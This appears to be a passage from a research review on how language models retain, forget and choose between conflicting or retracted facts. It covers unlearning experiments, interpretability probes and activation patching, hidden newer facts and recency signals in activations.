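Retractions of well-known papers should be more likely to reach a model, because news reports and blogs discuss them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. All were retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B recognised 16%, and DeepSeek R1 recognised 12%.

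The models had learned something about the retractions, since they wrongly labelled only about 0.1% of other papers as retracted. All three correctly identified the same 14 retracted papers, when the expected overlap would be less than one paper if their answers were unrelated. But their explanations were usually wrong. When they answered that a paper had not been retracted, their stated reason was often that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, so some may have failed to use information they had learned.

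Thelwall did not ask whether the models believed the papers' findings. A model could correctly report that a journal withdrew a paper and still state the paper's conclusion as fact. The negation neglect researchers recalled seeing a few cases like this in early, unpublished tests. A retracted paper often stays online with a notice above the unchanged text, much like the labelled documents in the negation neglect experiments. Ordinary web text also contains copies without the notice, so we can't tell from these cases whether the model ignored the notice or never saw it.

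### Removing a claim without replacing it

If no correction is available, a developer could try to train the old claim out of the model. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this with claims from computer science, medicine and retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about each claim, trained the model to forget the answers to one set and tested it on both. If the model had lost the claim itself, it should fail on both sets.

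One method, gradient difference, minimises

log p(old answer | question) + λ × [−log p(answer to keep | other question)]

The first term makes the old answer less probable, and the second, weighted by λ, preserves other knowledge. A second method, negative preference optimisation, also makes old answers less probable and includes a term to preserve other knowledge. The table shows exact-match accuracy on 141 claims from retracted papers and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

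| Model and method | Questions used to forget | Other questions, same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| Gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Preference method | 62.8% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| Gradient difference | 67.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| Preference method | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

In most cases, the models could no longer answer the questions they had trained on but could still answer others about the same claim. With the preference method, Llama could answer neither kind of question, but its general score also fell by almost 14 points, so it had lost much more than the retracted claims.

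The direction of the test also mattered. When Paul and colleagues applied gradient difference to the second set of questions in Olmo, accuracy on the first set fell from 87.9% to 54.9%. A looser score that accepts partial matches fell only from 94.7 to 82.5, so part of the drop may come from changes in how the model worded its answers. Forgetting can therefore spread from one set of questions to another, but not reliably. A developer can't assume that a claim is gone because the model no longer gives it in reply to the original question.

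## What remains inside the model of the losing claim

A model that names coach B may have lost the earlier claim about coach A, or it may still store that claim but give it less weight. Its answer is the same in both cases, so researchers look for the difference in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. They also search the activations for a record of when the model learned something.

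Researchers mainly use three methods to study what remains of the losing claim inside a model. A linear probe estimates a property such as truth from a weighted sum of activations. Slocum and colleagues trained probes of this kind. The logit lens converts the activations at a middle layer into next-token probabilities, which the model itself does only after its last layer. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhao and Zhu used it to trace the influence of the year.

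The first two methods show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that the logit lens ranks first at layer 10. Patching does test whether the model uses the information, but it can push a model into states it would never reach by itself.

### Models that keep both claims

Pham and colleagues used all of their contradictory biographies in the same training run, so neither version consistently came last. The dataset described 2,000 invented people, and for 1,000 of them a second biography named a different university or employer. After training, the two answers had average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, and the averages were at least as close in the other three models. When the researchers asked about each person in five wordings, GPT-2 XL favoured each answer at least once for 49% of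 the people, and the other models did so for 65% to 69%. The models had therefore kept both claims, and which one they gave often depended on the wording of the question.

The logit lens suggests that the two claims compete late in the network. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, predictions became steadily more certain through the middle layers, whether or not the training text contained contradictions. From about layer 40, predictions became even more certain in the version trained on one biography per person, but less certain in the version trained on contradictions. The other models showed the same pattern in their last few layers. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, so it could miss a conflict that begins there.

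Pham and colleagues then tried to switch a model's answer from the contradictory one to the original. In one intervention, they replaced the output of a single attention layer with the output from a model trained only on the original biographies. In another, they multiplied the output of 30 attention heads (the parallel units within attention layers) by five, using the heads that most supported the original answer. They repeated both tests with real facts from DynamicQA, half of which they contradicted with altered passages. The table shows how often the answer switched.

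| Model | One layer replaced, invented people | One layer replaced, real facts | 30 heads amplified, invented people | 30 heads amplified, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

Replacing a layer brings in activity from a second model that learned only the original answer. If the tested model then switches to that answer, this shows that the layer influences the choice, but not that the tested model still stores the original claim. Amplifying attention heads gives better evidence of storage because it uses only the tested model's own activity.

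Answers about real facts were harder to switch, perhaps because fewer heads supported just one of the two answers. To look for a group of heads that resolves conflicts in general, the researchers also patched the heads that contributed strongly in at least half of all cases. This switched only 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of those about real facts. The researchers suggest that separate parts of the network retrieve each claim and that the stronger signal determines the answer. The evidence is incomplete because they intervened only on attention, not on the feed-forward layers, where other research has located much of a model's factual memory.

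### Newer facts hidden behind older ones

Released models sometimes keep a newer fact but still favour the one it replaced. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 cases in which one person had succeeded another in a post, such as head coach or head of government, and tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a newer fact as hidden if the model favoured the old name when asked "Who is the head coach?" but favoured the new name, and gave it a reasonable probability, when the question began with "As of" and a suitable date.

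Hidden facts explain only some outdated answers. Llama 3.1 8B favoured the older name in roughly 4,700 cases, and about 600 of them met the researchers' criteria for a hidden fact. In the rest, the model may never have learned the newer name well, or the date may not have been enough to bring it out.

To find where the date has its effect, the researchers copied the activation at the last token of the dated question into the undated one. Copying it at a single late layer switched 72% to 85% of the hidden cases to the newer name. They also calculated the average change in activations that a date produces and added it to the activations for the undated question. This switched 52% and 62% of cases in the two Qwen models, compared with 26% and 18% for a random change of the same size. In Llama and Mistral, it switched only 5 to 7 percentage points more cases than a random change did.

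These tests compared the probabilities of two names. When the models wrote their own answers, no intervention consistently produced the newer name, so the newer fact was present only in a weak sense. The training order of these models is also unknown, so we can't tell whether the hidden claim came before or after the one the models favored. A date in the question often brings out the newer name, but a developer would struggle to find the questions that need one, since a probe trained to detect hidden facts did little better than chance.

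### Traces of facts that a model no longer gives

In a twenty-fact test where the order of the facts was known, O'Neill and colleagues measured the log probability of a sentence stating each fact before the model learned it, immediately afterwards and at the end. In 54 cases across three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact at the end, but the sentence stating that fact had kept a median of 69% of its gain in log probability. For example, if learning a fact had raised the log probability from −60 to −20, keeping 69% of that gain would leave it at about −32.

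Most of the wrong answers in these cases drew on later facts, so the model seems to have answered from those facts while retaining some of what it had learned about the earlier ones.

But a sentence can become more probable without the belief it expresses being recoverable. All the facts were written in similar formats, so some of the remaining gain may come from the model's familiarity with those formats. The researchers did not try to recover the missing answers, and they acknowledge that their evidence for lost access is indirect.

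Palit and colleagues recovered missing answers by undoing part of the later training. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts, which made it fail on many old ones. They then subtracted the strongest single component of the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts the model had failed to give, including some that never returned during continued training. Subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model fail on some of the new facts, but it gave correct answers on more old facts than an unedited model that was equally accurate on the new ones.

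The removed component was a change that many new facts had in common. If a model learns that B has replaced A at one club, much of the change may be specific to that club, so removing a shared component might not bring A back. The experiment also did not test direct contradictions.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) examines direct replacement, though through model editing instead of ordinary training. The researchers found a mask that switches off a small share of the edited weights, and it reversed over 70% of edits they had not used to find it. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the edits mostly block retrieval of the original fact and leave the fact itself in place. Ordinary training on many documents changes the weights far more widely, so a single mask may not reverse it.

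How long such traces last may depend on the learning rate. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a model on sequences from an artificial grammar, then deleted half the rules and continued training. The model soon stopped producing sequences that used the deleted rules, but it could still interpret those rules when they appeared in its input. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

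The model stopped using the deleted rules after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and stopped understanding them after a time proportional to 1/η². With a tenth of the learning rate, the first change would take ten times as many steps and the second a hundred times as many. If facts behave similarly, a late claim trained at a low learning rate could change a model's answer long before it erased the earlier claim. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment removed rules and did not replace one fact with another. The researchers found a similar delay in a bilingual model that they continued to train on only one language.

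These results suggest that restoring an old belief can be easier than teaching it from scratch. A date, a different wording or a small change to the weights may be enough to bring it back. A corrected error may therefore remain in the weights, and an unusual question could draw it out. But the error will not necessarily return by itself, and it did not do so in Tian and Rizoiu's corrected Llama and Gemma models.

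In all the experiments that track known facts, the later training is much shorter than a full pretraining run. These experiments do not show that a model would retain a trace of coach A if the name last appeared in its training data hundreds of thousands of steps earlier.

### Whether a model records when it learned something

A model that stores both claims could in principle favour the later one if it also stored some sign of when it learned each. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for such a sign in Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases so that the model could not use what it already knew about them. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on one group after another, using questions and answers about details such as birth dates and occupations.

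The researchers then asked what each alias meant, in a wording the model had not seen in training, and averaged the activations for each group. When they projected the six averages onto a plane, they lay almost on a straight line in the order of training. Four runs with different aliases produced nearly parallel lines, which suggests that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

The activations for individual people overlapped much more than the averages, but a probe could still distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers tested the probe on people they had not used to train it, so it could not have memorised their groups. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially early ones. The main result also held for several Qwen2.5 models and for a larger Llama model trained with LoRA.

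The signal reflects both how recently and how much the model was trained on a group of people, not when it was first trained on them. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group's average moved to the recent end of the line. Sometimes neighbouring groups moved with it and their order reversed. Training on a group for 15 epochs instead of 5 also moved it towards the recent end. A claim that appeared often in training might therefore look like one that appeared recently.

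The difference between the groups also reflects more than the time since the model last saw them. The researchers trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six groups shuffled together, so that it had seen every group equally recently. A probe could still separate the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. Accuracy fell mostly in the first few epochs and then levelled off, perhaps because removing a harmless distinction does not reduce the training loss.

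Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the probe was only detecting that the model is more confident about people it has seen recently. Using a model trained in two stages, they selected examples so that both groups had the same mix of confidence levels, measured in seven ways from the model's output. They also matched the groups on six properties of the activations, including their overall size. At eight of the last ten token positions, probes trained on the matched examples did about as well as probes trained on equally many random examples.

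The researchers also matched the groups on the model's loss on the preceding tokens, which made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy at most positions. Matching them on the uncertainty and variety of the model's sampled continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points. Confidence therefore explains part of the signal but not most of it. When the researchers trained a model on all the groups mixed together from the start, the probes could not tell the groups apart.

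The study shows that a probe can read a recency signal in the model, but not that the model uses it to choose between claims. Each person belonged to only one group, and none of the facts conflicted. After extra fine-tuning, the model correctly identified which of two stages an unfamiliar alias came from about 80% of the time, so it can use the signal when trained to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues left conflicting data to future work, and no follow-up seems to have tested it yet.

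One of their smaller experiments suggests that the signal would be much weaker for conflicting claims. Both training stages covered the same people but asked different questions about them, such as birth date in one and occupation in the other. Probes identified which stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and even this ability disappeared after mixed training. Reports naming coach A and coach B are about the same club, so they resemble this experiment more than the main one. A model might record how recently it trained on the club without recording which coach's name came later.

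Models also contain a signal of whether a fact is likely to be out of date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify facts that had changed after a model's cutoff, such as who coaches a team. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, the probes rated the changed one as more likely to be outdated 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The models could not have read about these changes, but they may have learned which positions often get new holders. That doesn't seem to fully explain the result, because a formula based on each position's past rate of change scored 71% on facts where the probes scored 91%.

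The researchers also tested whether a related signal affects the models' answers by removing the direction in the activations that separated outdated answers from correct ones. This changed none of 300 answers in Llama 2 and fewer than 10% in two other models. The researchers suggest that models compare the competing names and store the result without using it to answer. However, the direction they removed was almost unrelated to the one their probe reads, so the models may still use the probe's signal.
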